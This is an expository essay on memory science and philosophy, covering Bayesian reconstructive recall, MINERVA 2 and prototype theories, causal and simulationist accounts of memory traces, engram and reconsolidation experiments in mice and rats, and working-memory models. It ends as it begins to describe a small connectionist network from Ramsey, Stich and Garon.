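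For example, suppose cups are 8 cm tall on average, with a spread of 1 cm, and Anna correctly remembers a particular cup as 10 cm tall. If her memory for heights has a noise of 1 cm, w = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and she should answer 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9 cm. If the noise is 2 cm, w = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and she should answer 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.4 cm.

Both answers are worse than the 10 cm she remembered. But Anna doesn't know that her memory is right this time. A memory of 10 cm could come from a 9 cm cup that she remembers as too tall or from an 11 cm cup that she remembers as too short, and 9 cm cups are much more common. If she has to recall many cups, blending gives the smallest average squared error (assuming that both cup heights and memory errors follow bell curves):

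| Memory noise | Always trust the memory | Always say 8 cm | Blend the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 cm | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |

So a biased answer can be more accurate on average than an unbiased one, but it is less accurate for unusual cups. With a noise of 2 cm, Anna would recall a 12 cm cup as 8.8 cm on average, and her mean squared error would be 10.4, against 4 if she had relied on her memory alone. Blending increases the error for any cup more than about 2.4 cm from the average. Only one cup in 70 is that unusual, but an experimenter who picks unusual cups will conclude that general knowledge makes recall less accurate.

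Hemmer and Steyvers (2009), in *A Bayesian Account of Reconstructive Memory*, tested the theory with fruit and vegetables. They first had 18 students set a slider to the smallest, average and largest size of each kind. Another 25 students saw pictures for two seconds each, at sizes within those ranges, and later set a slider to the size they remembered. A large strawberry and a small apple can be equally big on the screen. Knowledge of fruit in general would bias memory of both in the same way, but knowledge of each kind would make people recall the strawberry as smaller than it was and the apple as larger.

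The students used both kinds of knowledge. They recalled large items as too small and small ones as too large. Among vegetables shown at the same size on the screen, they recalled those that were very small for their kind as larger than those that were very large for their kind, by about 4% of the full scale. A habit of leaving the slider near the middle can't explain this difference, because it would have affected equal sizes equally.

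One result contradicted the basic theory. The students also saw abstract blue shapes in exactly the same sizes as the vegetables. They had no prior idea of how large such a shape should be, so the category average should have had no more influence than it did with vegetables, but it had more than twice as much. In the formula, w was roughly 0.6 for shapes, 0.8 for vegetables and 0.9 for fruit. Hemmer and Steyvers therefore changed the model so that memory noise depends on prior knowledge. In the revised model, people record an unfamiliar object less precisely, which leaves more noise for the average to correct. This produces the right general pattern, but they added the link to deal with the discrepancy and did not test the fit in more detail. If they are right, general knowledge affects how much detail people keep as well as how they fill in the gaps.

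The theory explains less about the skull in the office. The presence and absence of a skull can't be averaged, so the formula would at best predict that people doubt they had seen one. The eight who remembered it may have looked at it for longer because it was odd, which would have reduced the noise, but the formula takes the noise as given and can't predict this. Verbatim recall raises a similar problem, since an actor doesn't blend Hamlet's lines with the average speech. The formula allows for exact recall, because w approaches 1 as the noise approaches zero, but it doesn't explain how practice makes the noise so small. Metre and rhyme are general knowledge that may help the actor find the next word, but they help him choose among exact words without moving his answer towards a typical one.

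### Memory as compression

The same arithmetic says how much information the record contains. With bell curves, a noisy memory of a cup's height carries

½ log₂(1 + category variance / memory-noise variance)

bits, which is half a bit for a noise of 1 cm and 0.16 bits for a noise of 2 cm. The blended answer gets the smallest possible squared error out of so little information. Now suppose that Anna knew nothing about cups, and for all she knew their heights might have a spread of 10 cm. To reach the same squared error of 0.5, she would need ½ log₂(100/0.5), or nearly 4 bits. Her knowledge of cups saves more than 3 bits on every cup she remembers, and she has to store that knowledge only once.

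A compressed computer file can likewise be small if the program that opens it already has information about the regularities in the data. Nagy, Orbán and Wu (2025) apply this idea to human memory in *Adaptive Compression as a Unifying Framework for Episodic and Semantic Memory*, proposing that general knowledge lets people store experiences in compressed form. People still need detailed memories of some episodes, because they learn general knowledge from experience, and a memory that had already lost whatever seemed unimportant would be a poor basis for learning something new.

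An efficient code uses log₂(1/p) bits to record something with probability p. If 19 offices in 20 have books, recording that an office has them takes 0.07 bits, and recording that it doesn't takes 4.3. A skull that turns up in one office in a thousand takes 10 bits. A memory with limited capacity would save the most space by forgetting the skull and the absence of books, and most of the students did forget the skull. But surprising facts can also be the most useful ones to remember. A theory of memory as compression therefore has to specify which errors matter to people and how much. If theorists can choose this after seeing the results, the theory will fit whether people remember the skull or forget it.

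### Does anyone store the average?

People may store the category average that blending requires. In *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas* (1968), the psychologists Michael Posner and Steven Keele taught people to sort patterns of dots into categories. Each category had a prototype, a pattern that summarised its typical characteristics, and the experimenters made the other patterns by moving the prototype's dots. People never saw the prototypes during training, but they later sorted them about as well as the patterns they had learned, and better than other new patterns. In a second study in 1970, Posner and Keele found that performance on the prototypes held up better over a week than performance on the patterns people had seen. This suggested that people had extracted the prototypes during training and stored them separately, in a form that faded more slowly.

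Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, showed that a memory without any stored prototypes could behave in the same way. His computer model, MINERVA 2, keeps a separate trace of every episode. A trace is a list of features, each 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means that the model has no information. A cue is a list of the same kind. When a cue arrives, the model compares it with all the traces at once and returns a single list, the echo:

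1. For each trace, multiply each feature by the corresponding feature of the cue and add up the products. Divide the sum by the number of features that are not zero in both lists. This gives the similarity S.
2. Cube the similarity to get the activation of the trace, A = S³.
3. Multiply every feature of each trace by the activation of that trace, and add up the results over all the traces, feature by feature.

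Suppose the memory holds four episodes with the same label, such as the word "dax". One feature, with the value 1, represents the label. The other four features describe a pattern, which in each episode differs from (1, 1, 1, 1) in one place.

| Episode | Label | Pattern | Activation when the cue is the label | Activation when the cue is the pattern (−1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (−1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.008 | 0.512 |
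| 2 | 1 | (1, −1, 1, 1) | 0.008 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | (1, 1, −1, 1) | 0.008 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 0.008 | 0 |

If the cue is the label alone, each trace matches it on one feature out of five, so its similarity is 0.2 and its activation is 0.2³ = 0.008. In each place of the pattern, three traces have a 1 and one has a −1, so the sum is 0.008 × (3 − 1) = 0.016. The echo for the pattern is (0.016, 0.016, 0.016, 0.016), which is proportional to the prototype (1, 1, 1, 1), although no stored trace has that pattern.

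If the cue is instead the first pattern without its label, the first trace matches it on four features out of five, so its activation is 0.8³ = 0.512. Each of the other traces agrees with the cue on two features and disagrees on two, so its similarity is 0. The echo is therefore an exact but scaled-down copy of the first episode, including its label. The same store returns a particular episode or a general summary, depending on the cue.

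Hintzman's simulations used 13 features for the pattern and 10 for the category name. In the example he shows, memory held nine episodes of one category, each differing from the prototype in four places. Given only the name, the model produced an echo that differed from the prototype in only one place. The average correlation between echo and prototype rose from 0.62 with three episodes to 0.79 with nine.

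The model also forgot in the way that had seemed to require a stored prototype. Hintzman erased each feature of each trace with a probability of 75%. Before this, the model classified patterns it had stored very well, because each had a trace that matched it exactly. Afterwards it had lost more of its accuracy on those patterns than on the prototypes. An old pattern depends heavily on its own trace, whereas the prototype is fairly similar to all the traces in its category, and what one trace has lost another may still have. The slower forgetting that Posner and Keele found therefore doesn't show that people store a prototype. (The model forgot faster than people do, until Hintzman gave it six copies of each pattern.)

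MINERVA 2 reconstructs the prototype without saving storage space. The 18 traces in the main simulation contain 414 features, while three prototypes with their names would need only 69. A system can therefore reconstruct a summary at the time of use while storing more than the summary would require, and even while storing every episode in full.

Hintzman's model has to store its traces separately because it cubes each trace's similarity to the cue to get that trace's activation. If activation were equal to similarity and all traces had the same number of features, the model could add up the products of every pair of features over all the episodes, much as Hopfield's network does, then delete the episodes and still give the same echoes. With cubing, the model has to compute each episode's similarity to the cue before it adds anything up. Hintzman cubes similarity to favour close matches. A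 trace with a similarity of 0.8 to the cue counts 64 times as much as one with 0.2. Without the cube it would count only four times as much, and a few irrelevant traces could outweigh it.

### The case for a stored prototype

Exemplar theories, such as Hintzman's, hold that people classify things by comparing them with remembered examples, while prototype theories hold that people compare them with a stored summary. Salthouse, in *Number of Memory Representations in Perceptual Concepts*, looked for evidence of the summary in response times. People usually take longer to decide whether an item belongs to a set they are holding in mind when the set is larger. Salthouse applied this to dot patterns and concluded that people start with several specific representations of a category but settle on a single generic one after moderate practice. The conclusion assumes that more representations take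 longer to check. This assumption doesn't hold for MINERVA 2, which contacts all its traces at once.

Patients with amnesia provide another argument for a separate store of prototypes. Knowlton and Squire (1993), in *The Learning of Categories*, found that such patients could classify new dot patterns about as well as other people, although they were much worse at recognising the patterns they had trained on. If both abilities relied on the same traces, one might expect both to suffer. In a doctoral thesis, Curtis (2017) examines the alternative with a single-store model based on MINERVA 2, simulating amnesia by lowering the quality with which the model records each item. Hintzman's forgetting simulation suggests why this might be enough, since many poor records can together preserve the general shape of a category even when none is good enough to identify a particular pattern. This impairment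 therefore doesn't prove that the brain has a separate store for prototypes, though how large a gap between the two abilities a single store can explain is a quantitative question.

An experiment by Elio and Anderson, which Hintzman discusses, is harder for exemplar theories to explain. People learned about the members of two fictional clubs, then assigned newcomers to one of them. They did better when two known members shared the same features with the newcomer than when each shared different ones, as though they had stored a general rule about those features. MINERVA 2 initially showed no reliable difference between the two conditions, with 71% and 68% correct. Hintzman then fed each echo back into the model as a new cue, and by the third echo the scores were 72% and 57%. This reproduces the direction of the effect, but almost entirely because the model got worse in the second condition.

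Prototype theories have trouble explaining how people classify random patterns. People tend to put a random pattern into the category that had the most examples in training. If more examples produced a sharper prototype, the pattern should be easier to reject from that category. In MINERVA 2, a larger category has more traces that might resemble the pattern by chance, and the model assigned 34% of random patterns to the category with nine examples and 22% to the one with three. But in some experiments, people showed less of this tendency, or none, when told in advance that the test would use the categories equally often, so the tendency may partly be a habit of giving the most familiar answer.

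The two kinds of theory can also be combined. Hintzman thinks people sometimes do store a summary. When someone reflects on what a typical bird is like, they attend to the echo itself, and this experience leaves a trace like any other. He doubts that such traces contribute much when people classify the next bird, because an actual bird resembles past birds more than it resembles an attempt to define one.

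### Concepts made for the occasion

Typical characteristics change with the situation, which is hard to explain if they are stored once. In an experiment by Roth and Shoben (1983), people rated coffee as the most typical beverage, then tea, then milk, and they kept this order after reading about secretaries on their morning break. But after reading about a truck driver having a doughnut at a truck stop, they put milk before tea. A single prototype can't easily produce both orders, since tea is more similar to coffee than milk is.

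Hintzman reproduced the effect by adding four context features to every trace. He trained the model on a "tea" pattern in one context and a "milk" pattern in the other, then tested it with slight variations of both. In the first context, it correctly classified 90% of the "tea" patterns but only 45% of the "milk" patterns. In the second, it correctly classified 68% of the "tea" patterns and 88% of the "milk" patterns. The context is part of the cue, so it affects which traces contribute most to the echo. Hintzman suggests that a schema might be a temporary structure of this kind, formed when a cue arrives, and he thinks Bartlett may have meant much the same.

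The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou had shown in *Ad Hoc Categories* (1983) that people can also form categories they have probably never used before, such as things to take out of a burning house. People agree fairly well on which things are good examples of such a category, as they do with birds or furniture, although they are unlikely to have had a prototype ready. Barsalou later found that a person's judgment of what is typical shifts over time, even for ordinary categories such as birds. When people rated the same examples again a month later, their two sets of ratings had a correlation of about 0.8.

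Casasanto and Lupyan (2015) argue in *All Concepts Are Ad Hoc Concepts* that people construct every concept each time they use it, rather than retrieving it from a store. When people hear the word "dog", they construct a concept of a dog from whatever the word and the situation activate, and no part of it needs to be the same on every occasion.

The philosopher Edouard Machery disagrees, arguing in *By Default* (2015) that people retrieve some information about a category quickly and automatically in every context. He calls this information the concept. An earlier experiment by Barsalou (1982) supports him. People were equally quick to confirm that skunks smell whether or not the sentence they had just read was about smell, but they were faster to confirm that a roof can be walked on if the sentence had suggested it. People seem to recall the smell whenever they read the word "skunk", but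 to recall that a roof can be walked on only when the context calls for it.

This is good evidence against the claim that everything about a concept varies, but not against the claim that people construct concepts when they need them. In a memory like MINERVA 2, nearly every trace of a skunk would include the smell, so nearly every cue containing the word would bring it back. Only a few traces of roofs would include someone walking on one, so the model would retrieve that detail only with help from the context. The model would then produce Machery's default information without storing it separately from the episodes. Casasanto and Lupyan still have to accept that something lasting makes the word "dog" bring to mind dogs and not cats. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether the word "concept" should refer to this lasting information or to what people construct from it.

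## Memory traces: what must survive of an experience

In *Remembering* (1966), C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher describe a painter who agrees to paint an imaginary scene. He paints a farmyard with a house of a particular shape and colour and people in particular clothes, and believes he has made it all up. His parents recognise it as a place he saw once as a child. Martin and Deutscher think he is remembering the farmyard without knowing it. General knowledge of farms might explain a barn, but not this house with these people, and a coincidence in so many details is hard to believe. The painter must have kept something from seeing the farmyard as a child. Philosophers still disagree about what he must have kept, and about whether remembering always requires it.

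### The causal theory

Martin and Deutscher's account is known as the causal theory of memory. Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, quote its three conditions. For a public event, such as a car accident, they come to this:

1. The person now represents the event, within certain limits of accuracy.
2. The person observed it.
3. The person's experience of the event helped to produce a state, or a series of states, that in turn helped to produce the present representation.

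The painter meets all three. Someone who invents a scene that happens to match a forgotten one fails the third.

The third condition is too weak as it stands. In another of Martin and Deutscher's cases, Kent has an accident and tells his friend Gray about it. A second accident then wipes out Kent's memory of the first, and Gray tells him what happened. Later Kent forgets that Gray told him, but he can still describe the first accident accurately. Kent's experience helped produce this description, because without it Gray would have had nothing to tell. But most people would say that Kent has learned about the accident again and doesn't remember it.

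Martin and Deutscher therefore require that some state produced in Kent by the experience, called the memory trace, still be at work when he is prompted. Anna may need a dozen hints to remember a party, but she still remembers it if her own trace contributes. Kent's second accident destroyed his trace of the first, so whatever he now knows about that first accident comes from his conversation with Gray.

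An experience can leave lasting effects that aren't memories. Suppose an accident makes a man so suggestible that he believes whatever anyone tells him about his past. If someone then describes the accident to him accurately, the suggestibility it caused helps to produce his own accurate account. Martin and Deutscher exclude this case by requiring the trace to be a "structural analogue" of the thing remembered, like the groove of a record. According to Michaelian and Robins (2018), in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, such a trace contains at least as much information as the person recalls. This requirement is stricter than the accounting test, because the trace would have to include even the details that general knowledge could have supplied. Some later causal theorists require only that some of the remembered content come from the trace.

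The trace needn't be in the head. Martin and Deutscher imagine creatures that carry metal boxes given to them at birth. While connected to the boxes, the creatures remember as people do, without consulting them, but when separated from the boxes they can remember nothing. By contrast, a student who can't remember some chemical formulae might burn them into his palm with a hot needle. The record is then part of his body, but in the examination he remembers only what he wrote on his palm.

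### Traces that mix experiences

Martin and Deutscher's version of the causal theory requires each trace to come from a single event. *Propping up the Causal Theory*, by Langland-Hassan, calls such traces monogamous and calls a trace promiscuous if many experiences have shaped it and it helps a person remember many events. If the brain stores memories in a shared set of connections, as a Hopfield network does, its traces are promiscuous. Robins, quoted by Langland-Hassan, objects that such traces "do not have individually distinguishable causal histories". If the painter saw two similar farmyards and both changed the same connections, the trace doesn't determine which one he is remembering.

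Experiences that share connections can still each have a causal link to later recall. Each may have changed the connections by a definite amount, and without that change the person might not have recalled it. But nobody could tell from the connections alone what each experience contributed, because an increase from one and an equal decrease from another would cancel out. This is a problem in Kent's case, because if his accident and Gray's story both changed the same connections, applying the theory requires separating two influences that the brain has added together.

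In *Misremembering* (2016), Robins argues that even some memory errors depend on traces with content. People who study a list such as "bed, rest, tired" often recall the word "sleep", which wasn't on it. Someone who had kept nothing from the list would have no reason to make this mistake rather than any other.

### Remembering without a trace of the event

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian once defended a causal theory but gave it up in *Mental Time Travel* (2016). On his new view, simulationism, remembering an event means imagining it in a particular way. The event must belong to the person's own past, and the representation must come from a properly functioning system that aims to represent that past. The system may use information from any number of experiences and needn't use any from the event itself. Michaelian allows that people can remember an event in their past that they didn't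 experience.

Some of the evidence concerns imagination. In *Simulationism and Memory Traces*, De Brigard describes studies of patients with amnesia who also had difficulty thinking about their own future, and brain scans in which many of the same regions were active when people remembered and when they imagined. Michaelian and Robins set out a further argument, which is based on gradual change. Some details of a memory come from the event and some from elsewhere. The argument uses a series of cases in which fewer and fewer details come from the event, until none do, though the same mental process may be at work throughout. Michaelian sees no reason why the last case should be different in kind.

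Simulationism has trouble explaining why Kent doesn't remember the accident, since his account is accurate and relying on a friend's testimony is a fairly dependable way of representing the past. Michaelian has come to accept that relearning can count as remembering. Langland-Hassan points out another consequence, using the example of a runner who learns from her exercise log that she went running 459 days ago. She has had the same shoes for two years, so she can picture tying them that day, and the picture is probably accurate. By Michaelian's conditions, she seems to remember tying them that day, and every other time she tied them. The painter doesn't meet the conditions, because he was trying to depict an invented scene.

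Defenders of a causal link also argue from reliability, using the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, one helps to cause the other or they have a common cause. Suppose Anna uses her eight mugs equally often and names the right one nine times out of ten, with her errors spread evenly. The probability that she used the blue mug and recalls a blue one is 0.9 × 1/8, or about 0.11. If her answers didn't depend on which mug she used, it would be 1/8 × 1/8, or about 0.016. By Reichenbach's principle, the difference must have a causal explanation.

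The argument works for the colour of the mug but not for its handle, which Anna would get right without any link to that morning. She could also have learned the colour from a friend who saw the mug. A simulationist can therefore accept that people need information from the event to recall its unusual details, and still deny that this information has to come from their own experience.

### A link without content

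De Brigard, who defended a form of simulationism in 2014, now thinks that it needs traces. He imagines watching a boat capsize with his friend Andrea. The next day he remembers it and she doesn't, or she remembers it with fewer details. Both of them saw the boat, so something between the experience and the recall must explain the difference. This is a good reason to think that traces explain how people actually recall things, but it doesn't refute Michaelian's claim that a person could in principle remember without one.

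De Brigard describes a memory trace as a disposition. Seeing a boat produces a pattern of activity across the cortex, in which different areas process colours, sounds and smells. The hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each temporal lobe, forms connections with the active areas, and he calls these connections an index. When a question about boats later reactivates part of the pattern, the index helps to restore the rest as closely as possible. The index doesn't represent anything about the boat itself, but makes the cortex more likely to return to a state that does.

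De Brigard gives the example of a Beatles song whose chorus he memorised as a string of sounds before he knew any English. Years later, having learned the language, he heard the song again, remembered the words and understood them for the first time. His memory combined sounds stored years earlier with a meaning that depended on what he had learned since.

Other philosophers say that the trace has no content. Langland-Hassan mentions Markus Werning as one of them. On Werning's view, called trace minimalism, the trace connects the hippocampus with only a fragment of the cortical pattern. The fragment needn't stand for anything, just as a few scattered letters from a sentence needn't mean anything. General knowledge of how things usually go together completes the pattern. Minimalists compare this with perception, in which the brain builds a rich scene from sparse signals from the eyes. Someone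 who saw a cat chasing a bird might later recall a cat chasing a butterfly, if both scenes fit the fragment.

Minimalists distinguish representing something from carrying information about it. The metal strip in a thermostat carries information about the temperature because it bends as the temperature changes, but its parts don't stand for parts of anything. This disagreement is about the form of the trace, since by the accounting test Anna's trace must still carry 3 bits about her mug, whether or not anyone calls them content. The man in the suggestible state is harder for minimalists, because his state is also a causal link without content. They require the process to be reliable, but his would be too if he had honest friends. To exclude him, they would probably have to require the trace itself to supply the information that makes an account accurate, which brings them closer to Martin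 and Deutscher.

### Forgetting through repetition

Langland-Hassan tries to save the causal theory while accepting that traces are promiscuous. He remembers making saag paneer, which he has made only once, six months ago. He first made steel-cut oatmeal three months ago and has made it about once a week since. He can easily picture making oatmeal but can't remember the first time, and he thinks he would remember it if he had never made it again.

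If each occasion left its own trace, it isn't obvious why later traces should make the first inaccessible. If the traces are too similar to tell apart, it would be odd for the brain to keep so many. But if all the occasions shape one trace, it isn't clear how anyone remembers a particular visit to a familiar shop. Langland-Hassan compares shared traces to stage props, which a theatre can use in many plays, and suggests that something else connects a memory with its event. For the paneer, this is his belief that he has made the dish only once. Cooking it produced the belief, which now helps produce the memory. He lost the corresponding belief about oatmeal the second time he made it, although the shared traces kept improving.

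This can't be how people remember things they do every day. For those, Langland-Hassan appeals to the fact that people process something more easily when they have recently perceived it. Jonah locks his door, walks to the lift and wonders whether he locked it. He could picture himself locking it at any time, but it is easier just after he has done it, and the ease makes the picture feel familiar. In experiments by the psychologist Bruce Whittlesea, people read a word through visual noise and said whether it had been on a list they had just seen. With less noise, they read the word faster and were more likely to say, wrongly, that it had been on the list.

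On this account, Kent doesn't remember the accident, because his beliefs about it came from Gray. But the belief about the paneer has to contain a lot of information. Most of the props may be older than the meal, so something has to record which of them belonged together that evening. Langland-Hassan includes their arrangement in the kind of event that the belief is about, which puts the information about the event in the belief instead of the trace. His proposal also doesn't cover events that are neither unique nor recent, such as one of several similar dinners last year that someone can still tell apart. He presents his two mechanisms as possibilities and expects that there are others.

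### Switching on a memory with light

Neuroscientists have looked for the engram, the physical trace, by marking nerve cells that were active during an experience. Very active cells switch on certain genes. Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic Stimulation of a Hippocampal Engram Activates Fear Memory Recall*, altered mice so that this also made cells in one part of the hippocampus produce a protein that responds to light. A drug in the food blocked the process, so the researchers could take the drug away for a chosen period and tag only the cells that were active then. The experiment went as follows:

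1. While still on the drug, the mice got used to one box, with light shining into the hippocampus. They showed little fear.
2. Off the drug, they received electric shocks to the feet in a different box. The cells that were active there became sensitive to light.
3. Back on the drug, they returned to the first box. The researchers switched the light on and off in periods of three minutes, with 20 pulses a second while it was on.

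Mice freeze when frightened, and these mice froze more often when the light was on, although nothing bad had ever happened to them in that box. In other mice, the researchers had tagged cells during a visit to a box without shocks, and shining light on those cells didn't cause freezing.

The tagged cells are therefore connected in some way with the fear. But the researchers' tag had already marked which cells the light should activate, so the mouse's brain only had to supply a route from those cells to freezing. Freezing is also a crude measure, since a mouse would freeze whether it pictured the box in detail or was merely afraid. The experiment is consistent with the cells holding a detailed record, but also with their acting as a switch that starts a reconstruction or simply causes fear.

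*Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus* by Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013) provides stronger evidence that these cells carry information about a place. The researchers tagged the cells that were active while mice explored a harmless box A. The next day they shocked the mice in box B while using light to activate the tagged cells. When the mice went back to box A, they froze, although they had never been shocked there. They froze much less in an unfamiliar box C. The light was off in these final tests, so box A itself must have reactivated enough of the tagged cells to cause the freezing. Box C must have reactivated too few to cause as much, so the cells' activity distinguishes the two boxes.

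The same procedure failed with cells in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, where the sets of cells that respond to different boxes overlap more. Telling two boxes apart takes only 1 bit. The mouse was standing in the box at the time, so its surroundings supplied the detail, as in the picture-recognition tests, and the trace only had to favour one alternative. An index of the kind De Brigard describes could do this without containing a description of the box.

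In *Engram Cells Retain Memory Under Retrograde Amnesia*, Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015) gave mice a shock and then immediately injected them with anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making new proteins. The next day, these mice froze much less in the box where they had been shocked than mice that had received only salt water. But when the researchers used light to activate the tagged cells in a different box, both groups froze about equally. In the mice given salt water, the tagged cells had stronger connections and more of the tiny spines that receive signals from other cells. The drug prevented both changes, but it didn't change the tendency of tagged cells in one part of the hippocampus to connect with tagged cells in the next. Ryan and colleagues suggested that this pattern of connections stores the memory. Stronger connections would then be necessary for an ordinary cue to trigger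 recall.

A failure to recall something is therefore poor evidence that the brain has lost every trace of it. The amnesic mice must have kept something from the shock, since activating cells tagged during a harmless visit doesn't cause freezing. The tag again makes it hard to tell how much they kept, because the drug may have destroyed whatever led from the sight of the box to the right cells, and the tag replaced it.

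Another finding complicates the idea that the pattern of connections holds the memory. In *Synaptic Architecture of a Memory Engram in the Mouse Hippocampus*, Uytiepo and colleagues (2025) used electron microscopes to reconstruct connections between two regions of the hippocampus after mice had learned something. Cells that had been active during learning showed no strong preference for connecting with each other. Instead, they had more contacts in which a single ending reaches several cells, whether or not those cells had also been active. The two studies examined different pathways with different methods, so they don't directly contradict each other, but preferential wiring between engram cells may not be the rule.

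### Changing a memory by recalling it

A trace can also change after the experience. Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000) taught rats to expect a shock after a tone (*Fear Memories Require Protein Synthesis in the Amygdala for Reconsolidation After Retrieval*). A day later they played the tone again and immediately put anisomycin into the amygdala, a brain region important for fear. The next day, these rats froze much less at the tone than rats that hadn't received the drug. Rats that received the drug without hearing the tone stayed afraid. The effect was the same when the researchers played the tone 14 days after training, but it disappeared when they gave the drug six hours after the tone.

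The usual explanation, called reconsolidation, is that recalling a memory makes its trace unstable for a few hours, until new proteins stabilise it again. The experiment shows that one memory can be affected while others are left alone, which De Brigard takes as further evidence that each memory depends on something specific in the brain. It doesn't show what the trace contains, because freezing was again the only measure. Nor does it show that the drug erased anything, since Ryan and colleagues used the same drug and could still bring back the fear with light.

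The causal theory can accommodate a trace that changes, since Martin and Deutscher allow for "successive states". But suppose that Kent never had his second accident, and Gray mentions the colour of the other car while Kent is recalling the crash. If Kent's brain adds the colour to the trace as it stabilises, a later memory of the crash will contain both something he remembers and something he learned from Gray, drawn from the same trace. A theory could then say that he remembers the crash but not the colour, although he may be unable to tell the two apart.

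### A store that trains a network

Spens and Burgess (2024), in *A Generative Model of Memory Construction and Consolidation*, describe a computer model that has both a store of episodes and a network that reconstructs them. The store, which stands for the hippocampus, is a modern Hopfield network. It learns each event from a single presentation and, unlike the original Hopfield network, has a separate unit for each memory. Given a cue q, it returns a weighted average of its memories m₁, m₂ and so on, where the weight of each one is

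pᵢ = exp(β mᵢ·q) / Σⱼ exp(β mⱼ·q).

Here mᵢ·q is the sum of the products of corresponding values, and β determines how strongly the network favours the best match. Suppose the network stores three memories, (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), and the cue is the first memory with its last value missing, (1, 1, −1, 0). The sums are 3, −1 and 1, respectively. If β is 3, the first memory gets 99.75% of the weight, and the network returns it almost exactly. Even a cue of random noise will usually resemble one memory slightly more than the others, so the network still tends to return one of its memories.

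In Spens and Burgess's model, the store replays memories at random to train the second network, a generative network that stands for the cortex. An encoder compresses each replayed image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the image from the list. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the original and the reconstruction. It also keeps the distribution of these lists close to a standard bell curve so that the decoder can turn a new list into a plausible new image, which allows the same network to imagine as well as recall.

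The generative network's weights hold what the replayed episodes have in common, with no separate record of any of them. When the network reconstructs a handwritten digit, the result tends to look more typical than the original, much as people's memories of places and stories become more typical. In a fuller version of the model, the store keeps the short list of numbers instead of whole images, along with the details that the generative network predicts badly. For Anna's breakfast, the list might represent a table laid in the usual way, and the store would add the blue mug. The store would also keep a separate record of a skull in an office, because the network would predict it badly.

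Spens and Burgess suggest that the brain's stored record of an episode can fade once the generative network reconstructs the episode well enough. Any details held only in that record would then be lost. For example, if Anna used each of eight mugs equally often, the generative network could reconstruct all eight, but it couldn't determine which one she used on a particular morning unless the cue narrowed down the options.

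Spens and Burgess's model conflicts with De Brigard's view of the hippocampus. He doubts that the hippocampus keeps a compressed description of events, partly because something would have to decompress it, and partly because researchers failed to read the content of memories from hippocampal activity alone. In the model, a decoder in the cortex does the decompressing, which answers the first objection. The second needs to be tested by experiment. A patient with hippocampal damage, whom De Brigard quotes, provides some support for separating the two systems. Asked to imagine the main hall of a museum, he described a glass ceiling and big doors with brass handles, though in less detail than healthy people would. The simulations show only that a brain could work as the model does.

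### Keeping something in mind without constant firing

People also remember things for a few seconds, such as a telephone number they are about to dial, which psychologists call working memory. When a monkey has to remember a location, some cells in the front of its brain keep firing until it can respond. For a long time most neuroscientists thought that this firing was the memory. On that view the brain doesn't have to reconstruct anything, because the representation stays active the whole time.

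Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks (2008), in *Synaptic Theory of Working Memory*, proposed that the connections could hold the item instead. When a cell fires, each of its connections releases a fraction u of the chemical transmitter it has available. Firing raises u for a while, because calcium builds up at the connection. Afterwards it declines according to

u(t) = U + (u₀ − U) exp(−t/τ),

where U is the resting value, u₀ the value just after the firing and τ the time constant. With their values of U = 0.2 and τ = 1.5 seconds, six spikes in quick succession raise u from 0.2 to about 0.79. It is still 0.50 a second later and 0.28 after three seconds. The supply of transmitter recovers much faster, with a time constant of 0.2 seconds, so for a second or two the group of cells that fired has unusually strong connections. A weak signal to all the cells in the network will then make this group fire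 together, which raises u again and renews the memory.

The signal is the same whichever item the network is holding, so it can't provide information about the item. If there are four groups of cells and the right one fires, the connections must have held 2 bits. This differs from the experiments with light, in which the researchers' tag determined which cells became active.

In *Dynamic Hidden States Underlying Working-Memory-Guided Behavior* (Wolff, Jochim and colleagues, 2017), participants saw two striped patches, and a cue indicated which one to remember. During the delay, the researchers flashed a bright pattern irrelevant to the task and recorded the response with electrodes on the scalp. From this response they could tell the tilt of the relevant patch's stripes, but not the other's. In a second experiment, participants had to remember both patches, one of them for later use. While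 participants weren't attending to that patch, the researchers couldn't read its tilt from the ongoing signal, but they could after a flash.

The flash was the same for every tilt, so the information must have come from the participants' brains, but their cells may have been active before the flash. In *Pinging the Brain with Visual Impulses Reveals Electrically Active, Not Activity-Silent, Working Memories*, Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021) reanalysed the data. They found that they could detect the tilt of the unattended patch without a flash by measuring the strength of the brain's alpha rhythm, which rises and falls about ten times a second, instead of the raw voltage. The earlier analysis had been too weak to detect it. A flash might make a faint but continuous signal easier to read, for example by reducing variation between trials.

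Recordings from single cells haven't settled the matter either. Some researchers report steady firing throughout the delay. Others find short bursts with gaps between them, and argue that the firing looks steady only because experimenters average over many trials. Even if the gaps are real, the memory that bridges them may not be a special kind of working memory. Beukers, Buschman and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Is Activity Silent Working Memory Simply Episodic Memory?* that when people return to something they had stopped attending to, they may retrieve it from the same long-term system that stores memories of last week's events.

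## A small network that holds sixteen propositions in one set of weights

At any given moment, people aren't thinking about most of their beliefs. Someone may believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials but rarely think about it, so something must persist between those occasions. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that if it persists the way information does in the weights of certain neural networks, then nobody has beliefs as people ordinarily understand them. They trained a small network to illustrate this kind of storage.

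### Two networks

Network A has 16 input units, one output unit and four hidden units, which lie between input and output. Each input unit is on or off. The first eight encode an animal and the other eight a property, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 for dogs, followed by 00001111 for fur. An output near 1 means "true" and an output near 0 means "false". Ramsey and colleagues used backpropagation, a standard training method that repeatedly compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the weights a little to reduce the error. They stopped when the network gave more than 0.9 for every true proposition and less than 0.1 for every false one. The training set contained these sixteen propositions (a dash marks a combination they left out):

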